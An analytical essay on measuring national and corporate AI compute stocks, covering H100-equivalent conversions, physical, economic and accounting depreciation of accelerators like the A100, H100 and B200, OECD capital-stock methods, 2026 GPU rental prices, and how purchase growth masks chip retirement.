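# Accelerator obsolescence and the effective size of national and corporate AI compute stocks

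## AI chips, compute stocks and the meanings of depreciation

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that specializes in the arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. A country's or company's compute stock is the total capacity of the accelerators it holds at one time. Analysts usually estimate it by adding up chips sold, but most of these estimates don't account for chips aging. Suppose a company filled a data center in 2021 with 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's flagship. Does that data center count for less today, and in what sense?

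In one sense, AI chips hardly depreciate, since an A100 that still works performs as many multiplications per second as it did when new. But the electricity it uses could now power newer chips that do roughly three times the work, and its owner's accountants may already value the whole purchase at zero. Distinguishing these meanings of depreciation requires defining some terms, first for the chips and then for ways of counting them.

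### What an accelerator does

A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Running the network means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, billions of times for each word that a large language model writes. An accelerator can do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two identical pieces of silicon in one package that share eight stacks of memory. Each piece has 24 cores that multiply matrices (grids of numbers) and 48 that do simpler element-by-element work.

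A developer trains a network by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its weights to improve its outputs. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its weights fixed, to respond to requests.

The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists 312 trillion FLOP/s, or 312 TFLOP/s, for the A100 with 16-bit numbers. Speed depends on the number format. FP16 uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4; INT8 also uses 8 bits, but represents only whole numbers. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The A100's speed doubles exactly, to 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4. Shorter formats also cause larger rounding errors, so developers adopted them only as they learned to keep those errors harmless.

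A chip gets the full benefit of a format only if its circuits support it. The A100 supports INT8 but not FP8. The H100, from the next generation, Hopper, supports both, and the Blackwell generation after that adds FP4. An older chip can sometimes get around a missing format. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) notes that Hopper chips can store weights in FP4 and calculate in FP8, which captures part of the gain. Huawei's chip, like the A100, lacks FP8, so Zuo and colleagues used INT8 to run DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model. They report accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.

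An accelerator must move a model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units before it can multiply them. It keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) identifies HBM as the most expensive component. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read that memory, which is 3.35 terabytes per second on an H100.

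A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. To write one token (a word or a piece of one) for a single user, the chip must read every weight once. A chip that reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second can therefore write about 48 tokens a second, although its arithmetic units could handle about 14,000. Operators narrow the gap by processing many users' requests together, so that each reading of the weights serves them all. Even so, the Institute for Progress describes inference as usually limited by memory bandwidth and training as typically limited by arithmetic.

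The last factor is the speed of the links between chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on eight 80-gigabyte chips. According to Zuo and colleagues, DeepSeek spreads the model across groups of 144 H800s, a Chinese-market version of the H100, to generate text. Chips that share a model constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow link leaves them idle. On the A100, Nvidia's NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes per second, which NVIDIA (2020) puts at almost ten times the speed of PCIe Gen4, the standard connection inside servers.

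### Sales, stocks and computation over time

Statements about "how much compute" a country has can refer to three different quantities, and the units do not always give away which.

Chip sales in a period are a flow. The research organization Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public estimates of these sales, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes its method. A sample record in that document gives an estimate of 147,645 Nvidia A100s shipped in February and March 2022, with a 90% range of about 113,000 to 191,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

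The stock of AI chips consists of those in service at a given moment. Cumulative sales give an upper bound on this stock, because some of the chips sold have failed, are in storage, or are waiting for a building with power. Epoch AI acknowledges that *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery, whether or not they have been switched on, and does not subtract retirements, which it expects to matter little while sales grow this quickly. Yet its overview treats chips sold as chips in use. It reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, then uses the same sales data to give Nvidia's share of the capacity "in use worldwide".

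Computation over time is the number of operations the stock actually performs, measured in FLOP rather than FLOP/s. The 10,000 A100s have a combined peak of 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so they would complete 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations if they ran at peak for a year. No real cluster does this. At 40% of peak, an assumption for illustration, the year's total is 3.9 × 10²⁵. Idle chips count toward the stock but perform no operations, so two companies with equal stocks can get very different amounts of work from them.

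### Converting an A100 by hand

To add A100s to TPUs and Ascends, analysts need a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) counts each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, FP8 or INT8, because it understands that both inference and training at the major laboratories now rely widely on 8-bit numbers. For a mixed fleet the sum is

H100e = Σ (number of chips of each type × 8-bit speed of that type ÷ 8-bit speed of an H100).

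Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). At 16 bits, an A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 performs 989 trillion, a ratio of 0.315, so the 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100e. The ratio is the same at 8 bits (624 ÷ 1,979). It rarely depends on the number format, because most chips double their speed when the number of bits halves.

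The division is simple, but the right inputs are harder to find. NVIDIA lists the H100's FP16 speed as 1,979 TFLOP/s, twice the number used above. According to a footnote in the NVIDIA datasheet, the listed speeds assume sparsity and are halved without it. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips weights that equal zero, and it helps only with networks that have zeros in the right places. "Dense" speeds don't assume this shortcut. Dividing the A100's dense 312 by the H100's sparse 1,979 gives 0.16, which counts each A100 at half its correct value. A comparison by Tom's Hardware contains the opposite error, listing the H100's dense FP16 speed as 495 TFLOP/s, half the true value, beside a correct 8-bit figure.

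The chips that matter most for the American and Chinese stocks compare as follows, with all speeds dense.

| Chip | First shipped | FP16 speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1.6 or 2.0 | 0.32 |
| A800 | 2022 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
| H800 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.00 |
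| H20 | 2024 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 2024 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.00 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,300 | about 190 | about 8 | about 2.3 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 2,300 | about 290 | about 8 | about 2.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 750–800 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.76–0.81 |

Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, to comply with successive American export limits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reports that the company cut both processing performance and link speed on the A800 and H800. Their 16-bit speed was unchanged, so each matches its parent chip in the table. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, against the A100's 600. For the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, while the chip reads its memory about a fifth faster.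 The H200 uses the same logic silicon as the H100 with more and better memory, so a count in H100e treats the two as identical.

The rows for the two Blackwell chips, B200 and B300, hold approximations rather than datasheet values, partly because Nvidia sells the chips in several forms. You et al. put the speed per chip 10% higher in the combined GB200 and GB300 systems than in the standalone versions. Power draw gives a rough check on the B200's speed. According to Epoch AI, the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. The A100 delivers 312 TFLOP/s at 400 watts, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts, so this method gives about 2,300 TFLOP/s for the B200.

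Published figures for the Ascend 910C differ. You et al. use 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, while the throughput and efficiency that Zuo et al. report for Huawei's own system imply about 1,500 at 8 bits, or about 750 at 16 bits. This difference is small compared with the gap between the chip's specifications and its performance in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's performance, well below the 76% or more in the table. H100e is calculated from specifications and leaves out memory, software and the links between chips.

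According to the Institute for Progress, Colossus, the data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025. The H100s and H200s add up to 200,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the GB200s add another 75,000. They make up 13% of the chips but supply 27% of the capacity.

### Three meanings of depreciation

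The H100e formula does not include a chip's age, so the 10,000 A100s count as 3,150 H100e in both their first year and their sixth, as long as they all work. Any loss has to be accounted for separately, and "depreciation" can mean any of three losses.

Physical depreciation is the loss of capacity because chips fail or wear out. Suppose 200 of the A100s fail in a year and the company does not replace them. It now has 9,800 chips, each as fast as before, for a total of about 3,090 H100e.

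Obsolescence is the loss of a working chip's value because newer chips do more for the same money, power or space. Unlike physical failure, its effect depends on the owner's circumstances. The 10,000 A100s draw up to 4 megawatts, before cooling and other overheads. That power would run about 4,000 B200s, with a capacity of about 9,200 H100e. If the company is short of electricity, it forgoes the extra capacity of the B200s each year that it keeps the A100s plugged in, even if every A100 works perfectly. If it has power to spare, that loss largely disappears, and the A100s are worth running for as long as their output covers their upkeep.

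How long a chip stays useful also depends on the task. Epoch AI measured the time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model (one of the largest of its day) trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5. An A100 that followed the median would have left frontier training in the spring of 2024. The chips still worked after that, and Epoch AI notes that older designs remain in wide use. Institute for Progress expects the interval to shorten because Nvidia has moved from releasing a new generation every two or three years to roughly one a year.

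A chip's share of the world's compute also falls when others buy more chips. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into physical chips and has TSMC manufacture them, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. The whole A100 data center equals less than 0.2% of that quarter's shipments. Its output hasn't changed, but its share of the world's compute has fallen sharply. That matters to an owner trying to keep up with a rival, but not to one trying to finish a given piece of work.

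Accounting depreciation is the schedule on which a company writes off a chip's purchase cost, whatever the chip's condition. The 10,000 A100s cost $120 million, excluding servers and buildings, at the $12,000 per chip that You and colleagues record for early 2022. A company that bought them at the start of 2021 and wrote them off evenly over six years would deduct $20 million a year and value them at zero on its books from the end of 2026. If it chose four years instead, it would deduct $30 million a year and reach zero at the end of 2024. The choice changes reported profit in each of those years but not how many H100e the company owns, so an analyst who subtracted written-off chips from a compute stock would remove machines that may still be in use.

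## Price, output and survival: three ways to discount an older chip

A write-off schedule is a poor measure of what old chips can do, so an analyst needs another rule for counting a five-year-old A100 beside a one-year-old B200. National statisticians faced the same problem long ago with trucks, machine tools and office computers. *Measuring Capital* (2009), an OECD manual, is their main guide. It treats an asset as both a source of output and a store of wealth, and an asset's output and value can decline at very different speeds. In the manual's example, a six-month-old car may work as well as a new one and still sell for 20% less.

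### Three stocks from one purchase record

The calculation starts with each year's purchases and the survival function, the share of those purchases still in service at a given age. The gross stock counts every survivor as if it were new. The productive stock also multiplies the survivors by an age-efficiency profile, which gives the work an asset does at each age as a share of the work it did when new. The wealth stock (or net stock) uses an age-price profile instead, which gives the asset's market value at each age as a share of its value when new. For one batch of N identical chips of age a:

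- gross stock = N × S(a)
- productive stock = N × S(a) × e(a) × w
- wealth stock = N × S(a) × p(a) × P

Here S is the survival function, e the age-efficiency profile and p the age-price profile. A new chip has capacity w, in H100e, and price P. Summing over batches gives the fleet's totals.

The OECD values the gross stock at the prices of new assets, though for a single chip model a count of working units serves the same purpose. The OECD treats the gross stock mainly as a step toward the other two. Analysts have often used it as a stand-in for productive capacity, which works only if assets do not slow down with age.

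### A chip as a one-hoss shay

Economists call an asset a "one-hoss shay" if it gives full service until the day it fails. The name comes from a comic poem by Oliver Wendell Holmes about a carriage that runs perfectly for a hundred years and then falls to pieces all at once. The OECD suggests parking lots and warehouses as plausible examples. For ordinary machinery, statistical agencies usually assume a gradual decline, and several of them use the formula

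e(n) = (T − n) ÷ (T − b × n),

where n is the asset's age, T its service life and b a number that sets the shape of the curve. A value of 1 for b gives the one-hoss shay. The American and Australian agencies set b at 0.5 for machinery, so a five-year-old machine with a six-year life counts for only 29% of its original output.

A GPU is much closer to the one-hoss shay, because it does not slow down while it works. The fit is imperfect, since a chip waiting for repair does nothing and then returns to service. Many chips also leave service without failing, because the owner wants their power or rack space for newer ones. For these, the OECD leaves the age-efficiency profile unchanged until retirement and then drops it to zero. Obsolescence can therefore shrink a productive stock only when owners take chips out of service.

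The price of a one-hoss shay starts falling at once, because each year of use leaves one year less to sell. The OECD values an asset as the sum of its future rents, each discounted for the wait:

price = c₁ ÷ (1 + r) + c₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … ,

where c₁ is the first year's rent after running costs, c₂ the second year's, and r the rate of return that the owner could earn elsewhere. The table below applies this to a chip that lasts exactly six years, with r at 10%. In one column rents stay level, and in the next they fall 22% a year as newer chips make computing cheaper. The last column shows a plain 30% annual fall in price.

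| Age (years) | Work done | Price, level rents | Price, rents falling 22% a year | Price falling 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 100% | 57% | 35% | 34% |
| 5 | 100% | 21% | 10% | 17% |

With falling rents, the chip loses about two-thirds of its price in three years but none of its output, so a 30% annual fall in price does not imply that a chip has slowed down.

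### Three generations in one fleet

In 2026, a hypothetical company owns 100,000 five-year-old A100s, 100,000 three-year-old H100s and 100,000 one-year-old B200s, all still working. The B200s are in GB200 systems, so each counts as 2.5 H100e. For illustration, the launch prices are $12,000, $28,000 and $36,000, and each then falls 30% a year. These launch prices are within Epoch AI's ranges of $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100, $27,000 to $35,000 for the H100 in its first two years, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200 in a GB200 system.

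| | Units | Computing power (H100e) | Market value | Purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100,000 (33%) | 31,500 (8.3%) | $0.20 billion (5.5%) | $1.2 billion (16%) |
| H100 | 100,000 (33%) | 100,000 (26%) | $0.96 billion (26%) | $2.8 billion (37%) |
| B200 | 100,000 (33%) | 250,000 (66%) | $2.52 billion (68%) | $3.6 billion (47%) |
| Total | 300,000 | 381,500 | $3.7 billion | $7.6 billion |

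The productive stock, 381,500 H100e, measures what the fleet can compute. The wealth stock, $3.7 billion, matters to a lender who might have to seize the chips and sell them. The company paid $7.6 billion for the fleet, which is the relevant figure for judging whether the investment was worthwhile. A six-year write-off schedule would leave $4.6 billion of that on the books. Accountants like purchase cost because they can check it against invoices, but the OECD warns that it adds up assets at the prices of different years. Here that gives the A100s 16% of the total, twice their share of the computing power.

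### Why a price discount counts obsolescence twice

The company's 300,000 chips have the same combined peak speed as 381,500 H100s, and discounting them for lost value changes neither the number of chips nor their speed. An analyst might still think that 381,500 H100e overstates the company's compute, since a third of its chips are two generations old, and multiply each generation's H100e by the share of its launch price that it still sells for. This would reduce the A100s from 31,500 H100e to about 5,300, the H100s from 100,000 to 34,300 and the B200s from 250,000 to 175,000. The total would fall by 44%, to about 214,600. Applying the six-year write-off schedule in the same way would give about 263,600.

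Discounting older chips by price counts the newer chips' advantage twice, because the H100e weights already include it. Those weights count a B200 as eight A100s. An old A100 is cheap largely because a B200 is eight times as fast, so a price discount penalizes the A100 again for the same disadvantage. In the discounted total, one B200 counts as much as 33 A100s.

Statisticians ran into this with computers. The OECD describes how they convert purchases from different years into units of equal quality. A better new model then reduces the measured quantity of the old one, even though the old machine works exactly as before. H100e does the same for chips. To see what is left to discount, the manual sets out a regression (a statistical fit) on the prices of used assets, which in simplified form is

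ln(price) = constant + β × age + γ × model + μ × date + error.

β measures the effect of age alone, γ the quality of the model, and μ the movement of the whole market over time. The manual cites 1993 work by the economist Oliner showing that anyone who has already adjusted quantities for quality should depreciate them by β only.

Launch prices for the chips in the fleet allow a rough split of the assumed 30% annual decline in value. One H100e of capacity cost about $38,100 as A100s ($12,000 ÷ 0.315) and $14,400 as B200s four years later ($36,000 ÷ 2.5), so new computing power became about 22% cheaper each year. That accounts for most of the decline and leaves about 11% a year for age, because 0.784 × 0.893 = 0.70. Even the 11% may not reflect lost output. A one-hoss shay, an asset that works at full capacity until it fails, also sells for less as it nears failure, so a count of computing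 power should exclude that part of the discount too.

Personal computers offer a precedent. *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?* used a large database of second-hand prices and found that PCs lost roughly half their remaining value with each year of use. It attributed part of the loss to age and the rest to the steep fall in quality-adjusted prices for new PCs. A later study by Geske, Ramey and Shapiro, which the OECD quotes, found that age had a negligible effect on the value of resold PCs after allowing for obsolescence.

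The same thing happened in the stock of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, supplied 7.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in late 2022, or 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. Two years later it supplied slightly more, 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but its share had fallen to 21%. The arrival of the faster Hopper chips was enough to cause that fall without any price discount.

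Market prices reflect memory and power consumption, which H100e ignores, but they also respond to interest rates, shortages and rumors about the next generation. If an A100 is worse at a particular job than its speed suggests, it is better to give it a different weight for that job. A price discount would also have produced an odd result in 2026, when rents for old chips rose.

### Rents and resale prices in 2026

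Chip rents rose between January and late October 2026, whereas a 30% annual decline would have cut chip values by about a quarter. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used Ornn Data figures to find that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Rents for every model the firm tracked were 9% to 143% above the level implied by a six-year straight-line depreciation schedule.

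The direction is clearer than the size. The Russian technology site iXBT covered the same data in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), but gave 143% as the H200's rise since January, probably confusing it with the gap above the schedule. It also reported that rents for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering in the spring, so in March a decline of 30% a year would have looked far too slow. Measures also differ on the same day. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put an index of actual H100 transactions at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

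Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with rental prices. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented out every hour of the year would bring in about $24,000, while the 30% rule values the chip at $9,600. If electricity, the rest of the server, staff and idle hours took half of that income, the remaining $12,000 or so would still exceed the chip's estimated value. Buyers would pay so little only if they expected rents to collapse soon, which is possible.

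Rents can also be used to check the H100e weights. To combine different types of asset, the OECD weights each type by the cost of using it for a year, which for chips is roughly the rent. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), which uses a different index, from Silicon Data, put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and the B200 at just under $5. By August the H100 was close to $3 and the B200 was at $5.50 to $5.80. On these figures, one B200 was worth about 2.5 H100s in January, which matches its H100e weight, but only about 1.9 in August. The ratio fell because customers were short of computing power and bid up the older chip faster, not because either chip's speed had changed.

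Data on sale prices are scarcer than data on rents. Epoch AI's central estimate for a new H100 or H200 fell from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025, or 9% a year, whereas a 30% annual decline would have brought it to $15,000. These prices are for new chips, however, and the more expensive H200 raises the later figure. In China, *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a note from the price-reporting company SMM, recorded an asking price of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 machine in September 2026. Epoch AI cites a price of 2 million yuan for a server with eight of the similar H800 chips when Nvidia could still sell them there. SMM cautions that a single quote cannot establish the market level, and export controls make China a special case.

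Used prices may also understate what chips are worth to owners who keep them. The OECD discusses the "lemons" problem, in which buyers who cannot tell a sound machine from a faulty one offer less for both.

On this evidence, a rate of 30% a year was too high for 2026, although one year of shortage is not enough to establish the average over a chip's life. The choice of rate greatly affects the fleet's market value.

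| Annual fall in price | Market value of the fleet | A100s' share of market value | A100s' share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.0 billion | 11.8% | 8.3% |
| 20% | $4.7 billion | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| 30% | $3.7 billion | 5.5% | 8.3% |
| 50% (the rate for PCs) | $2.2 billion | 1.7% | 8.3% |

At a depreciation rate of about 20%, old chips lose value roughly as fast as new computing power gets cheaper, so the A100s' share of the fleet's value nearly equals their share of its computing power. If old chips' prices fall more slowly than that, the A100s' share of value is larger.

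## How much retirement changes the total in a growing stock and in a cut-off one

Removing an old chip from service reduces the total computing power of a stock, but a fall in the chip's price does not. The example fleet of 300,000 chips needed no subtraction because every chip still worked. Real owners lose some chips to failure and unplug others to make room. How much this reduces the total depends on how long chips last and how fast the owner was buying them.

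### The perpetual inventory formula

Statisticians call it the perpetual inventory method when they build up a productive stock from a running record of purchases. Since a working chip does not slow down, the age-efficiency profile drops out, which leaves

K(t) = Σ N(v) × w(v) × S(t − v).

K(t) is the stock in year t, in H100e, and the sum runs over every purchase year v. N(v) is the number of chips bought in year v, w(v) is the H100e per chip, and S(t − v) is the share still in service after t − v years. If an owner bought several models in one year, the sum needs a separate term for each.

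Analysts can estimate N from revenue and look up w in a datasheet. S is harder to find, partly because clusters that go offline are harder to track than clusters that start up, as Epoch AI notes.

### Epoch AI's lifespan curve for Nvidia chips

In early 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate the world's stock of Nvidia data-center GPUs. It started from its list of AI clusters, which records when each cluster began operating and how many chips of each model it had. It multiplied the number of chips by their prices to get the spending each quarter. This came to about a fifth of what Nvidia's accounts implied, so Epoch AI scaled the numbers up, assuming that the clusters it had missed held the same mix of models. It then multiplied each model's count by its dense 16-bit speed.

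Epoch AI also assumed that chip prices fall 30% a year, but only to work out how many chips a given amount of revenue would have bought. It did not mark down chips already in service.

The last step was to subtract failures. Epoch AI assumed that chip lifespans follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Five is roughly the geometric mean of 3 and 9, the ends of a range that it took from two studies of GPU failures, and the standard deviation is based on estimates from the research group AI Impacts. It also tried means of 3 and 9 years with the same spread. The three curves imply these survival rates:

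| Age (years) | In service, mean life 3 years | In service, mean life 5 years | In service, mean life 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 5 | 9% | 50% | 99.6% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 9% | 91% |

A five-year-old batch of chips could be nearly intact or nearly gone, depending on the curve, but the choice of curve had a much smaller effect on the total. With the 5-year mean, Epoch AI estimated the total at 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or about 4 million H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.7 × 10²¹. The estimate was 3 × 10²¹ with the 3-year mean and 4 × 10²¹ with the 9-year mean. The stock grew 2.3-fold a year in all three cases.

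Those totals are too heavily rounded to show how much computing power failures removed under each curve, but a simple model can estimate it. If purchases had grown at a steady 2.3-fold a year, failures would have removed about 3% of all the computing power bought under a mean lifespan of 5 years, 16% under 3 years and 0.1% under 9 years. Adjusting Epoch AI's central estimate accordingly gives 3.4 × 10²¹ for the 3-year mean and 4.0 × 10²¹ for the 9-year mean, which round to its published figures. Tripling the mean lifespan therefore raises the total by about a fifth.

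Other assumptions mattered at least as much. Varying the annual fall in price between 10% and 40% moved Epoch AI's total between 3 × 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹, and so did varying the delay between a chip's sale and its first use from one month to six.

The same curves remove a larger share of the example fleet's computing power. Suppose the company bought 100,000 A100s five years ago, 100,000 H100s three years ago and 100,000 B200s one year ago. With a mean life of 5 years, half of the A100s, 9% of the H100s and hardly any of the B200s would have failed, and the fleet would have lost 7% of its 381,500 H100e. With a mean life of 3 years, it would have lost 27%. The company loses a larger share than the world does because its purchases grew more slowly. It bought the same number of chips each time, so the computing power it added grew only as the chips improved, by about 1.7-fold a year.

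Epoch AI's curve covers only failures. For chips that owners replace while they still work, Epoch AI used its list of clusters, removing a data center's old chips once it knew they had been replaced. Some of those chips go to a second owner and may show up again as a new cluster, so the method can count them twice. Epoch AI argued that this could not matter much, because if the average chip stays in its first data center for three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips should make up less than 1 ÷ 2.3³, or one-twelfth, of the total. The same arithmetic explains why lifespan made so little difference.

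### Why growth hides retirement

Suppose the computing power that a buyer adds each year is g times what it added the year before. If it buys P this year, it bought P ÷ g last year, P ÷ g² the year before that, and so on. The purchases made more than a years ago form the same series with every term divided by gᵃ. Their share of everything ever bought is therefore

share older than a years = g⁻ᵃ.

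The same result follows without the series. Every chip in the cumulative total of three years ago is now more than three years old. If the total has grown 2.5-fold each year since then, it is now 15.6 times as large, and those older chips make up about 6% of it.

| Annual growth in purchases | Older than 1 year | Older than 3 years | Older than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 77% | 46% | 27% |
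| 2.3× | 43% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 2.5× | 40% | 6% | 1.0% |
| 3.3× | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

In the harshest plausible case, every chip lasts exactly three years. At 2.5-fold annual growth, only 6% of the computing power ever bought would be gone, so ignoring retirement would inflate the total only slightly. At 1.3-fold annual growth, 46% would be gone, and the uncorrected total would be nearly twice the real one.

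On Epoch AI's figures, failures reduced the working capacity of Nvidia's Volta generation, which preceded the A100, by about a quarter between late 2022 and late 2024, from 1.1 × 10²⁰ to 8.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Volta's share of all Nvidia computing power fell from 12% to 2% over the same two years, mostly because the total grew. If no Volta chip had failed, the share would still have dropped to about 3%.

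In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold worldwide had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average includes 2023, when growth was roughly sixfold as companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A later analysis by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, found growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull in sales between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

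These rates describe sales, and the stock can grow at a different rate when sales have grown unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. If no chips were retired, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the stock at the end of 2024 was less than a year old. Because of this buying surge, chips more than two years old would have supplied only about 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, compared with 14% under steady 2.7-fold growth.

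Slower growth would gradually make the stock older. If annual growth in purchases fell abruptly from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold, chips more than three years old would make up 24% of all purchases after three years and 35% after five, and would eventually approach 46%. An estimate that ignores retirement could therefore be close enough in 2026 but badly wrong a few years into a slump.

### What the current sales totals leave out

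Epoch AI's database of chip sales adds up shipments from 2022 onward. As of mid-2026, it still did not deduct dead chips, unlike the early-2025 estimate. When the database launched in January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Methodology* justifies starting in 2022 for Nvidia by citing a typical lifespan of 3 to 6 years and rapid sales growth, but it does not apply that lifespan to chips sold since then. Epoch AI calls the effect of depreciation "negligible".

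We can check this by applying the perpetual inventory formula to the sales records. The table below groups the January 2026 edition's sales by year, through September 2025, and applies the survival curve with a mean of 5 years.

| Year of sale | Computing power (million H100e) | Share of total | Average age in September 2025 | Still in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 1.7% | 3.2 years | 88% |
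| 2023 | 1.29 | 8% | 2.1 years | 97% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 32% | 1.2 years | 99% |
| 2025 (nine months) | about 9.5 | 58% | 0.3 years | 99.9% |

Failures would have removed only about 100,000 H100e from a total of roughly 16.4 million, or 0.6%. With a mean life of 3 years, the loss would be about 9%. But most of that loss would come from chips less than two years old, because 9% of chips fail in their first year under the 3-year curve. If every chip instead lasted exactly three years, the loss would be just over 1%.

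The starting date of the sales database causes an error in the opposite direction. By Epoch AI's earlier figures, the Volta and Ampere chips in service at the end of 2021 had a combined capacity of 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 330,000 H100e. The database leaves them all out. Those that still worked in 2025 would have raised the total by at most 2%, so the omission may well have outweighed the failures that Epoch AI didn't subtract. The database also lacks sales before 2024 for designers other than Nvidia and Google, which makes the stock look slightly younger than it was.

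Neither error is large compared with the other errors and uncertainty in these data. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded the correction of a bookkeeping mistake that had inflated its estimates of Nvidia chip ownership by around 1 million H100e, about 5% of the cumulative total. According to Epoch AI, most of the database's 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. Analysts estimating a world total therefore gain little from refining the lifespan.

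That remains true if the chips from 2022 and 2023 have aged badly since. Together they account for about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would put the total near 43 million H100e. Removing every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 would then lower the total by less than 4%. But an owner that bought most of its chips in those two years and few afterward could lose nearly all of its compute, with little effect on the world total.

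### When purchases stop

Imagine a country whose purchases of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year until a blockade ended them overnight. It can neither import chips nor make its own. If every chip lasts exactly L years, the chips still running t years later are those that were younger than L − t at the cut-off. By the same reasoning as before, their share of the stock that was working on the day of the cut-off is

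share remaining = (1 − g⁻⁽ᴸ⁻ᵗ⁾) ÷ (1 − g⁻ᴸ).

For a five-year life and t = 3, this is (1 − 2.5⁻²) ÷ (1 − 2.5⁻⁵), or 0.84 ÷ 0.99, about 85%. The table also gives results for Epoch AI's bell curves, in which some chips fail early and others outlive the average.

| Years since last purchase | Every chip lasts 5 years | Mean life 5 years, with spread | Every chip lasts 9 years | Mean life 9 years, with spread |
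|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 85% | 73% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 61% | 51% | 99% | 97% |
| 5 | 0% | 29% | 97% | 94% |
| 6 | 0% | 12% | 94% | 86% |
| 7 | 0% | 4% | 84% | 71% |

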